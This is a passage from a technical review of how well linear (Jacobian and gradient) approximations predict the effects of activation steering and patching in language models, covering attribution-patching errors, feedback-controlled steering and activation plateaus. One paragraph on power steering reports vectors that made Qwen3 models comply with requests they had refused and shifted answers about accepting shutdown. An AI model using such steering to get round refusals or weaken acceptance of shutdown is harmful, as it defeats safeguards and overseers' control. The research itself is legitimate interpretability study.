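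The errors of linear prediction add up across layers. Consider a model with one number per activation, in which every layer multiplies a change by 1.1 and adds 0.02 times its square. A change of 1 becomes 1.120, then 1.257, then 1.414. The product of the three Jacobians predicts 1.331, which is 5.9% too low, although the prediction for each layer alone is only about 2% too low. Starting from a change of 2 roughly doubles the three-layer error, to 11.6%.

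In a real model the errors are vectors and may point in different directions. If each of 20 layers adds an error equal to 2% of the length of the change, and later layers neither enlarge nor shrink it, the total error is 40% when all the errors point the same way and about 9% when their directions are unrelated. The error at one layer is therefore a poor predictor of the error at the output.

The same expansion gives the interaction between two steering vectors added at the same layer. The Jacobian products are linear, so they drop out when the separate effects are subtracted from the joint effect. The interaction in the activation at a later layer is the sum, over the layers in between, of

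r_k(change with both vectors) − r_k(change with u) − r_k(change with v)

each multiplied by the later Jacobians. A layer can thus have a large remainder for each vector alone and contribute nothing to their interaction, as long as the remainders themselves add.

### A direct test on one layer

Patrawala and colleagues checked the linear prediction directly before relying on it for their eigenvalues. They chose 46 Jacobians at random from cases in which one layer corrects the previous one. Their default model is Llama 3.1 8B. For each case they took a, the output of the previous layer, added α·a to the next layer's input, and compared the layer's actual response with the prediction α·Ja. The scale α ran from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Their error measure is

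error = ‖actual response − predicted response‖ / ‖actual response‖

For scales below 0.1 in absolute value, the error was consistently around 5%. The paper plots the results for larger scales without giving figures, and describes the Jacobian as a good approximation over the whole range. For a smooth function, the relative error of a linear prediction grows roughly in proportion to the step size when steps are small. If that proportionality held up to a scale of 0.5, an error of 5% at 0.1 would become about 25%, but this is an extrapolation.

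The scale α also differs from relative strength because it multiplies the output of one layer, whose norm is usually much smaller than that of the whole activation. If the output's norm were a fifth of the activation's, α = 0.1 would correspond to a relative strength of 0.02, and α = 0.5 to 0.1. Raj's steering experiments used a relative strength of 0.2.

The error measure compares responses and leaves out the vector that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. If a layer responds to a change d with −0.8d, then 0.2d remains after the two are added. A 5% error in the response is 0.04 times the length of d, which is 20% of what remains. If a layer barely responds, a 5% error in its response hardly matters.

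Another experiment in the same paper used larger perturbations, with α between −1 and 1. In the layers with the correction, the cosine similarity between the previous layer's output and the next layer's output changed almost linearly with α. This suggests a regular response up to a doubling of the previous layer's output. But the cosine measures only the angle to a single direction, so the rest of the response could be far from the linear prediction without affecting it. Both experiments also perturb the activation along a direction the model had just written, whereas a steering vector may point in a direction in which the layer rarely receives input.

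### Similar Jacobians at different inputs

A Jacobian is specific to one activation, and recomputing it for every prompt and every generated token takes a lot of compute. Skifstad and colleagues wanted to compute one set of Jacobians in advance and use it for all prompts, which works only if a layer's Jacobian varies little from one input to another.

They computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into input directions, output directions and singular values, which measure how strongly each input direction is connected to its output direction. For each pair, they kept the strongest few output directions of each Jacobian, weighted them by their singular values, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the two sets line up.

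For arbitrary prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in the middle. Prompts about a single concept, such as "cloud", gave more consistent scores across layers, with around 0.5 in the middle. Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern. When the researchers mixed programming prompts with Japanese text or adversarial prompts, the Jacobians matched better within each group than between groups, but some similarity between groups remained.

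The score leaves out most of what is needed to predict a steering vector's effect, including the input directions, which determine how strongly a layer responds to a given vector. Suppose one matrix turns a unit change in the first entry of the activation into a unit change in the first entry of the output, and another turns a unit change in the second entry of the activation into that same output change. Their output directions and singular values are identical, so the score is 1, but a steering vector along the first entry has an effect only through the first matrix. A matrix and its negative also score 1, although they predict opposite effects.

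The linear prediction between two points can be wrong even if their Jacobians match exactly. The sine function has a slope of 1 at both 0 and 2π. A linear prediction from 0 gives a rise of 6.28 at 2π, but the actual rise is zero. For any smooth function, the error over a step d is the average difference between the local Jacobian and the starting one along the path, multiplied by d. Bounding this error requires comparing how the Jacobians along the steering path act on d.

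The similarity scores are still evidence that a layer's Jacobian doesn't change completely over short distances. If it did, the scores would probably be close to those of random matrices, because activations from unrelated prompts can be far apart. But the scores are lowest in the middle layers, which are among the layers where researchers most often add steering vectors.

### What feedback control can hide

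Skifstad and colleagues used the precomputed Jacobians in a method that adjusts the steering as the model runs. At each layer, the method compares the activation's component along a concept direction with a target and adds a vector in proportion to the difference. It derives the form of this correction from the Jacobians using the linear quadratic regulator, a standard technique in control theory that balances distance from the target against the size of the intervention.

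They also prove a bound on how far the controlled activation can stray from a reference path. The bound has the same structure as the expansion above, with two changes. The controller subtracts a matrix K_k from each Jacobian A_k, so errors pass through A_k − K_k instead. Each layer also adds an error, because the reference path averages activations over many prompts, and a layer's output for the average input is not the average of its outputs. The bound assumes that each remainder r_k is at most ½L_k‖Δ_k‖² for some constant L_k.

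In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the bound held at every layer. This is a weak test of linearity because the researchers estimated each L_k as the largest value they observed in sampled runs of the same kind, so a violation would have been surprising. They report that the bound loosened for adversarial prompts and prompts in an unexpected language because the linearisation error grew, while the actual tracking remained stable.

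A controller can track its target stably even when the Jacobian is inaccurate. Suppose the Jacobian predicts that each layer multiplies a deviation by 1.1, but the true factor is 1.3. Without control, a deviation of 1 grows to 2.20 over three layers, and the prediction of 1.33 is 39% too low. If a controller subtracts 0.9 times the current deviation at each layer, each layer multiplies the deviation by 0.4 instead, leaving 0.06 after three layers. The deviation stays small because the controller keeps measuring the actual activation and correcting it, which a steering vector with a fixed coefficient does not do.

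Comparison with a simpler controller that used the same targets but no Jacobians gives some idea of what the Jacobians contribute. On highly toxic prompts with Llama-3-8B, at a target strength of 1, the simpler controller reduced toxic continuations from 39.7% to 2.7%, while the method with Jacobians reduced them only to 13.2%. At a target strength of 2, the simpler controller reached 0.3%, but its text was so repetitive that only 19% of its word pairs were distinct, compared with 69% for the unsteered model. The method with Jacobians reached 3.7% with 58% distinct pairs. The Jacobians seem to help keep the text coherent under strong steering, but this comparison doesn't measure how accurately they predict a change in activation.

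### Taking the steering direction from the Jacobian

The Jacobian can also be used to choose a steering vector. Power steering takes the Jacobian J from an early layer to a later one and searches for the input directions with the largest predicted change per unit of length, which are the right singular vectors of J with the largest singular values. The method starts from a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component along each right singular vector by the square of its singular value. With singular values of 3 and 2, five rounds increase the first component relative to the second by a factor of about 58.

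About 15 passes through the model are enough to find steering vectors for one pair of layers. In tests on Qwen3 models, these vectors could make a model comply with a request it had refused. Their effects on multiple-choice answers about accepting shutdown were comparable to those of vectors found by nonlinear optimisation.

The linear calculation was less reliable for ranking the vectors. Directions with smaller singular values sometimes changed the model's output probabilities more than the leading one. This may be partly because the method maximises the change at an intermediate layer, which may have little effect on the output. Many vectors also had a strong effect with one sign and a weak one with the other. The tests used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far steering moved the output probabilities from their unsteered values. To second order, this divergence is the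 same for a vector and its negative, so a large difference between the signs means that higher-order terms mattered at the strengths used.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use the Jacobian to reach a given change in a concept while disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible. Let J run from the steered activation to the final one, and let β be a direction in the final activation that measures the concept, such as the past tense. The gradient of the concept score at the steered layer is then q = Jᵀβ. The cost of a step d is approximately

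KL divergence ≈ ½ dᵀGd, with G = JᵀHJ

where H is the covariance of the vectors that convert the final activation into logits, weighted by the model's current token probabilities. The matrix G is the same as the softmax term that Azizi and colleagues separated out of the Hessian. The best direction is G⁻¹q, with a modified inverse because G is nearly singular.

For example, suppose steps of length a and b along two directions raise the concept score by a + b and have a penalty of ½(4a² + b²). To raise the score by 1, simple gradient steering moves 0.5 along each direction, for a penalty of 0.625. The better step moves 0.2 along the first and 0.8 along the second, for a penalty of 0.4.

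A large change in the concept takes several steps. On GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues can compute G and q exactly, and they recompute both after each step to get the correct local slope at the new activation. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, building the Jacobian would take thousands of products at every step, so they hold it fixed. A fixed Jacobian is adequate only to the extent that the best direction changes little over the steps.

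One comparison covered three kinds of verb inflection and held concept change equal across methods. In the median case, gradient steering that ignores the cost matrix disturbed unrelated tokens 1.30 times as much as *FishBack* on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 times as much on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times as much on Qwen3-8B. *FishBack* therefore kept its advantage with a frozen Jacobian, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the models and layers also differ.

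When the concept change is matched, a search finds the strength that produces the desired probability. The Jacobian therefore has to give a good direction but doesn't have to predict the size of the effect, which is the part of the prediction most likely to fail. Wang and colleagues argue that the direction remains accurate at strengths where the quadratic cost formula no longer is. But predicting whether the effects of two steering vectors add also requires accurate sizes.

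### The detached Jacobian

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) computes a matrix that reproduces a model's output to within rounding error. This matrix is not the derivative that predicts the effect of steering, so it doesn't settle whether steering effects are linear.

The method uses the fact that many transformer operations have the form M(x)·x, where the matrix M(x) depends on the input x. For one input, it computes the RMSNorm divisors, the attention weights and the gates, such as the factor σ(z) in a SiLU neuron, and treats them as constants. The calculation is called detached because the gradient doesn't pass through those quantities. If the layers have no bias terms, the network then reduces to a product of matrices that gives the original output when multiplied by the original input.

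The true derivative also includes the change in M:

change in M(x)·x ≈ M(x)·d + (change in M caused by d)·x

The detached Jacobian keeps only the first term. For x² written as x·x, freezing one factor at x = 3 gives 3 × 3 = 9, which is exact. At x = 3.1, the same frozen factor gives 3 × 3.1 = 9.3, but the true value is 9.61. The ordinary slope at x = 3, which is 6, gives 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6.

The detached Jacobian's relative error doesn't vanish for small steps, because its slope is wrong. For a SiLU neuron at z = 1, the frozen factor is 0.73 and the true slope is 0.93, so the matrix underestimates the response by about a fifth. At z = −1, the factor is 0.27 and the true slope is 0.07, so it predicts almost four times the true response. Freezing the divisor in a normalisation layer causes the same kind of error, as it does in direct logit attribution.

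Freezing the attention weights removes every effect that works by moving attention between positions, and such effects were substantial in Tanyel and Ayvaz's patching experiments. The detached Jacobian can describe how a model assembled one particular output, since it divides that output exactly into contributions from the inputs. Predicting the effect of a steering vector requires the ordinary Jacobian, which accounts for how the gates, attention weights and divisors change with the input.

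## Attribution patching compared with activation patching

Few experiments compare a Jacobian's prediction with the measured effect of a steering vector. But researchers have made an equivalent comparison many thousands of times, using two common methods for finding the important parts of a model. Activation patching reruns the model with one component's activation replaced, and attribution patching estimates the result of that rerun from a gradient. The difference between the two results is the error of the first-order approximation.

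### One effect, measured and estimated

Let h be the activation of a component, such as an attention head's output, and h′ its value on the other prompt. The patch adds the difference d = h′ − h. With f as the output metric and g as its gradient at h,

activation patching: effect = f(h + d) − f(h)

attribution patching: effect ≈ gᵀd

A patch is therefore a steering vector d with a coefficient of 1, added at one place in the model.

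Attribution patching became popular because it takes little compute. Activation patching needs one run of the model per component, while attribution patching covers every component with two forward runs and one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, Nanda calculates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, and that the gradient method is about 30,000 times faster. Researchers usually screen all components with the gradient and then rerun the model for the promising ones. Each rerun gives a measured effect to compare with the predicted one, on ordinary prompts and for components of many sizes.

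### Where the estimate worked at first

Nanda tested attribution patching on GPT-2 Small with pairs of sentences about John and Mary, in which the model has to name whoever receives a bag. The metric was the logit of one name minus the logit of the other. The estimate was good for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights of attention heads, and for the outputs of whole layers except the first MLP layer. It was also bad for patches that replace the entire residual stream at a position.

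Nanda explains this by the relative size of the change. Because of normalisation, a change counts as small or large in comparison with the rest of the residual stream, and one head's output is a small part of it. Estimates for patches near the final layer were surprisingly poor, since so little computation remains there that they should have been nearly perfect. Nanda attributes this to LayerNorm, whose gradient assigns zero effect to any change along the direction of the activation itself. LayerNorm can't be the full explanation, because removing it from GPT-2 left the accuracy of residual-stream estimates essentially unchanged.

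Nanda also points out a limitation that doesn't depend on the size of the change. Some heads copy a name only if the query carries information about which name appears twice and the keys carry information about where the names are. A gradient measures the effect of changing each part while the other is held fixed, so it misses their interaction. Activation patching of a single part misses it too, but a researcher can patch both parts in one run and measure the joint effect, whereas attribution patching always gives the sum of the separate estimates.

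In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made the first quantitative comparison in this line of work to find that attribution patching estimates effects poorly. They patched the connections between components in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimated and measured effects had an R² of only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that the gradient makes effects look twice as large as they are.

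A slope of about one half does not by itself show that attribution patching overestimates effects. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation, here √0.27 ≈ 0.52, times the ratio of the two spreads. The estimated and measured effects must therefore have had almost the same spread, in which case scatter alone would give a slope of about one half. Individual connections give better evidence of overestimation. Syed and colleagues took the connections with outlying estimates and moved each activation gradually from its original to its replaced value. The effect rose steeply at first and then flattened, so a straight line with the starting slope overshot. But they examined only outliers, and a connection is more likely to become an outlier if its estimate is too large.

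Their method still recovered known circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, better than an established method based on activation patching on most of their tests. A ranking of components can be accurate even when the estimated sizes of their effects are far off, but those errors matter for predicting how far a steering vector will move a logit.

They also warn against using the KL divergence from the unmodified model's output as the metric. It is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so its gradient there is zero, and so is the first-order estimate of every patch's effect.

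### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found two ways for attribution patching to miss an important component. The first is saturated attention weights, for which they devised the softmax correction. The second is near-cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −9.9, and the estimated total is 0.1, which is 90% too low.

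GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This removes the paths that run through the layer and breaks up the cancellation. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If a single later layer carried the whole indirect effect in a ten-layer model, the example would give 1.2 instead of 0.1. The result has no sign, so it is only a better guess at whether the component matters.

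Cancellation is a particular concern for steering. Patrawala and colleagues found layers that partly cancel the previous layer's output. When a steering vector's effect is the small difference between two large opposing effects, a modest error in estimating either one can be larger than the net effect.

### Splitting the error

Zhang and Wang carried out the broadest comparison, with models from five families and between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. They start from the exact error of attribution patching:

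error = ½·dᵀHd + remainder

The quadratic term is the curvature along the patch, and the remainder is at most L·‖d‖³/6, the bound given earlier. Dividing the quadratic term by the first-order estimate gives their reliability score:

reliability score = |dᵀHd| / (2·|gᵀd|)

A score of 0.1 means the largest omitted term is about a tenth of the estimate. At a score near 1, including that term could roughly double the estimate or reduce it to nearly zero. Researchers can compute the score before running any patch because it doesn't require the true effect.

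For one attention head in GPT-2, the score clearly warned of a poor estimate but understated the error. Head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated words, and its measured effect over 50 prompts of the two-names task was 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, which moved the head from 7th to 27th place among the model's 144 heads. Adding the quadratic term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The score is the size of the quadratic term relative to the original estimate, (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32. The actual error was 3.4 times the original estimate, because the effect still missing after the quadratic correction was larger than the quadratic term itself.

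The score is useful but crude as a general detector. On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose error exceeded half the effect. Only 36% of the flagged components had such an error, compared with about 16% of all components. The score did much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects, where a tiny denominator can inflate the relative error.

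### Correcting the estimate in one step or several

Adding the second-order term ½·dᵀHd to the estimate takes one Hessian-vector product and greatly reduces the error for most components. For attention heads in Pythia-410M, the median error fell from 4.4% to 1.0%. The full method of Kramár and colleagues, which combines the softmax correction with GradDrop, had a median error of 2.9% on the same prompts in Zhang and Wang's reimplementation.

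Adding a second-order correction to attribution patching can make the estimate worse when the patch is large. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), changing x from 0 to 3 has a true effect of about 0.95. The slope at 0 is 1, so the first-order estimate is 3. The second derivative at 0 is −1, so the quadratic term is −4.5 and the corrected estimate is −1.5, which has the wrong sign and is farther from the true effect.

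The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal pieces and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each:

effect ≈ Σ [g_kᵀ(d/K) + ½·(d/K)ᵀH_k(d/K)], for k = 0 to K − 1

where g_k and H_k are the gradient and Hessian at h + (k/K)·d. In the example, three steps give 0.75 and five give 0.88. The bound on the error becomes L·‖d‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps cuts it to a quarter.

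The next table shows the results on three tasks. In the two-names task, the patch comes from a prompt with the names swapped. The year task gives the year a war began and asks for the year it ended. In both the year task and the factual task, the patch comes from the same prompt with its third token replaced at random. The error is the average absolute error over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

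| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
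| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |

On the two-names task, five steps remove over 80% of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, as in the concave example, and five steps bring it only slightly below the uncorrected error. On the factual tasks, no correction makes much difference, and errors of 32% to 64% remain.

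These leftover errors probably have a source other than extreme nonlinearity. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the patch as described earlier, must also converge to the true effect with enough points. On the three factual tasks where both methods ran with equal compute, their errors differed by at most 0.5 percentage points. On the Pythia-410M names task, integrated gradients had an error of 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. If curvature along the path caused the error, the extra points should have reduced it. Rounding might matter where the true effects are small, or the output might change abruptly between the sampled points.

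### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that the dominant error in attribution patching comes from the response of the whole downstream network, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. For an MLP neuron with input z and activation function φ, the local curvature is φ″(z). The curvature of the output metric with respect to z was 2 to 66 times larger, depending on the model, and the two curvatures had a correlation of only 0.04. Using the local curvature to correct the estimates raised the error above 750%.

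The chain rule shows what this comparison includes. If D is the function that the rest of the model applies to the neuron's output, then

curvature of the metric = D″·φ′² + D′·φ″

The neuron's local curvature, φ″, contributes to the error only after being multiplied by D′, the metric's sensitivity to the neuron's output, which can be large, small or negative. Comparing the error with φ″ alone mixes two different units, so we should expect a low correlation and a bad correction even if the neuron's curvature causes most of the error.

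Other results in the same paper suggest that, for neurons, much of attribution patching's error often comes from the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and Wang patched neurons either before or after the activation function φ, with 27,393 comparisons each. Replacing the input z with z′ has the same effect on the model as replacing the output φ(z) with φ(z′), so any difference in error between the two attribution patching estimates comes from φ. The median error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. In Pythia-410M, the medians were 35.2% and 4.3%.

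The conclusion about downstream curvature holds better for attention heads and for the residual stream, where steering vectors are added. A change at either place passes through no activation function of its own and reaches the rest of the model through additions and linear maps, so all the curvature lies downstream. Computing it requires differentiating through the later layers.

### The terms between components

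The corrections treat each component as if it were patched alone. If d_i and d_j are the changes to two components, patching both adds a term d_iᵀH_ij d_j, where H_ij is the block of the Hessian that links them. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because they don't affect the ranking of individual components. For two steering vectors u and v, the corresponding interaction term is uᵀHv, so their study, the most detailed of first-order error, doesn't address whether steering effects are additive.

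As with steering vectors, one Hessian-vector product per component is enough to measure all the pair terms, so the number of products is proportional to the number of components, not to its square as they say.

An appendix describes a shortcut that computes the corrections for all components in a single pass. Differentiating along all the changes at once gives, for component i, the sum of d_iᵀH_ij d_j over every j. This sum combines the component's own quadratic term with its interactions with all the others, so isolating the effect of patching one component would require separating them.

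Results for sparse autoencoder features suggest that interactions matter. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many fixed vectors, called features, each scaled by its own intensity. Changing one intensity adds a multiple of that feature's vector to the residual stream, just as steering does. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on the two-names task. The first-order estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.9999 in one layer and 0.9996 in the other. When they replaced the entire residual stream in the same model, the estimates had a median error of 42.1%.

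The first-order estimate for a whole patch is exactly the sum of the estimates for its parts. But the error also includes an interaction term for each pair of parts, and *n* parts have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Many small changes can therefore each have an almost perfectly linear effect while their combined effect is not linear. The two results don't show how much of the 42% comes from interactions, because they use different prompts and accuracy measures, and the large patch's effect also curves more along its own direction.

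### Errors that repeat

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that first-order errors are systematic. On a single prompt, the errors of many components share a sign. Across prompts for the same task, each component tends to have a similar error, so averaging over prompts does not remove it as it would a random error. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

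Their method, Guided-AP, uses this pattern in two ways. For a single prompt:

1. Compute the first-order estimate for every component.
2. Measure the true effects of a small sample, drawn equally from components with large and small estimates.
3. Add the median error of the sample to every component not yet measured.
4. Spend the rest of the measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

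The median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If the sampled errors are −0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, the median is 0.02 but the mean is 0.09. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the method lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

To estimate average effects over many prompts, the method adds each component's average error on a few earlier prompts to its estimate. This cut the error of average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79% for attention heads in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, without any measurement on the prompts under study. Using the earlier measurements as the average effects gave errors 6 to 15 times larger, evidently because the effects varied much more from prompt to prompt than the errors did.

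A correction of this kind helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. A component whose error is large but changes sign has an average error near zero, so only direct measurement can correct its estimates.

Steering might suit this approach even better than patching, since the added vector is the same on every prompt, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The correction would be specific to one steering coefficient, because the quadratic part of the error grows with the square of the coefficient.

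### A model where the two methods disagree

Most of the evidence comes from models that predict text. But Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the output of self-attention at selected layers in the part of each model that generates movements.

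The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates were worst for reversed directions. At four layers of π0.5, they were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates had the wrong sign and were far too small in magnitude. Leaving out the reversed directions barely changed the correlation, although it raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251.

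Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation that only reversed directions trigger as a cause. Their metric may also contribute. It is the squared difference between the model's output and a target, which has almost no slope when the two are close. The KL divergence has the same problem. GR00T N1.7 had the same kind of metric, though, so this can't be the only cause. The two models also differ in how they take in language, and the experiment can't isolate which difference matters. Agreement between attribution patching and activation patching in GPT-2 or Llama doesn't guarantee agreement in a new type of model.

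### From patches to steering vectors

The patching results only partly apply to steering. A patch is the difference between two real activations, so the patched component takes a value the model produced. A steering vector is an average of such differences, multiplied by a coefficient the researcher picks because it works.

Averaging activation differences over prompts makes a steering vector shorter than a typical single difference. Suppose each difference has a shared part of length 3 and an orthogonal part of length 4 that varies at random between prompts. Each difference has length 5, but the average over many prompts approaches length 3. At a coefficient of 1, a steering vector should therefore usually be a smaller change than a residual-stream patch, so the median errors of 42% to 45% for such patches in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M probably overstate the error for steering. The median errors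 of 4% to 7% for single heads may be closer. The error also depends on the kind of patch, even for the same heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% for patches from a prompt with one random token, 16.1% for patches from an unrelated prompt, and 18.3% when the activation was set to zero.

The coefficient usually works in the opposite direction. For a steering vector a·u, the reliability score becomes

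|a|·|uᵀHu| / (2·|gᵀu|)

which is proportional to the coefficient. If the score is 0.05 at a coefficient of 1, it is 0.5 at a coefficient of 10. An estimate can be excellent at the scale of a natural patch and useless at the scale at which people steer.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how far apart these scales can be. They steered with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The unsteered prompts contained the same demonstrations with the answers shuffled. They defined the natural change as the difference between the last-token activations at the steered layer on a correct prompt and on its shuffled version. They chose the layer and coefficient on separate prompts, then tested on 64 new ones.

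At the coefficients that worked, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in activations in a Qwen model that put verbs in the past tense, and 26 times as long in a Llama model that translated English into Spanish. It produced 54% of the effect of a reference intervention in Qwen and 82% in Llama. The reference intervention copied the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and every later one. Copying them at the steered layer alone produced less than 2% of the reference effect, and a vector scaled down to the natural length had a similarly small effect.

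If the relative error of the first-order estimate kept growing in proportion to length, an error of 1% at the natural length would become 26% in the Llama setting and 77% in the Qwen setting. The ratio of steering length to natural length may be smaller elsewhere, since Shih and colleagues picked settings in which steering had a strong effect. In another of their experiments, on a model trained to track a changing state, the function vector was only 2.19 times as long as an edit that changed the model's internal representation of the state.

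Even a perfectly proportional response would produce very little effect at the natural length, 54%/77 ≈ 0.7% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82%/26 ≈ 3% in Llama. The weak effect there therefore doesn't show that steering is nonlinear. A straight line and a curve that stays flat before rising sharply could both pass through these points, and only measurements at intermediate lengths can distinguish them.

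## Flat responses to small perturbations and sudden changes

In many models, moving an activation a short way hardly changes the output, but moving it somewhat farther changes the output abruptly. Researchers call the flat range an activation plateau. The slope there is small and can't be used to predict where the output will shift.

### Moving one activation towards another

The basic experiment uses two prompts, A and B:

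1. Run the model on both prompts and record each one's activation at the last token, early in the model.
2. Replace A's activation with a point a fraction α of the way towards B's, and run the remaining layers.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from its value on A, and repeat for many values of α between 0 and 1.

Each run adds α times the difference between the two activations, so the experiment sweeps the coefficient of a single steering vector.

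Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, used a variant of it on GPT-2 Small. They took ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the activation entering the second layer through increasing angles, keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence from the unperturbed output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a randomly generated activation instead, the output changed as soon as the rotation began. A steering vector orthogonal to the activation needs a relative strength of 0.84 to rotate it by 40 degrees, about four times the strength Raj used.

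Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran the two-prompt version on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They changed the activation after the first layer and measured how far the final activation moved. For two sentences that differ only in their last word, "very" or "in", this distance stayed nearly constant near each end of the path and jumped in between. For two sentences ending in "mist" and "dust", it grew almost linearly. They call the flat areas stable regions and interpret the nearly linear growth as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region.

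They then took the median curve over 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The curve was close to straight in models with random weights. It became sharper as training progressed and was sharper in larger models.

Janiak and colleagues argue that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but the boundaries may separate tokens more than meanings. In their large sample, the pairs with the gentlest curves ended in the same token, even when the passages had nothing else in common, and the pairs with the sharpest curves ended in different tokens. After one layer, an activation probably still depends mostly on its own token.

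Stable regions are far larger than the linear regions of an MLP layer. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had opposite signs at the two ends of a path that typically crossed one boundary between stable regions. The count compares only the endpoints, so the gates may have switched together at the boundary or gradually along the path.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, the model they used for most of their experiments in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. The exception may therefore depend on the version of Gemma or on the method.

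### How the measure shapes the curve

KL divergence looks flat near zero even if the model responds linearly, because its slope there is zero and it grows with the square of a small change. For two equally likely tokens, direct calculation gives:

| Change in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 3.31 |

The divergence starts flat and then rises almost in a straight line, even though the logits respond linearly throughout. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) describe KL curves with the same shape in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Such a curve is therefore weak evidence of a threshold inside the model. The divergence can also show an interaction between two vectors whose effects on the logits simply add. If each vector raises the logit difference by 1, their separate divergences sum to 0.24, but their joint divergence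 is 0.43.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, checked this by perturbing GPT-2 Small just before the matrix that produces the logits, where no layers remain. The KL divergence still gave a step-like curve, so they preferred the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the perturbed and unperturbed final activations. A linear response gives a straight line on this measure, so a flat stretch followed by a jump indicates nonlinearity.

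Before the jump, their L2 curves were linear with a gentle slope, rather than flat. For paths towards another real activation, the slope differed from its initial value by more than 10%, on average, once the added vector reached a length of about 12. Activations at that layer typically have a length of about 56, so the response stayed close to linear up to a relative strength of roughly 0.2. The curves were steepest at about 0.37. Both figures varied considerably between prompts.

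The L2 distance has no sign, so it can't show whether the output moves in a consistent direction. Janiak and colleagues also plotted the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions for some dissimilar pairs, and it had the same flat stretches and jump. This is better evidence of a real threshold than any distance, but it covers only three pairs in the smallest model.

Averaging over prompts can hide a threshold, which is the opposite of KL divergence's effect. If the output jumps at a relative strength of 0.3 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the average rises in two smaller steps. Over thousands of prompts with different thresholds, the average rises smoothly, so a steering vector with a smooth average response may still act abruptly on each prompt.

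### Real, random and learned directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a random one, even when the random activations had the same mean and covariance as real ones. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive along the directions of its own features.

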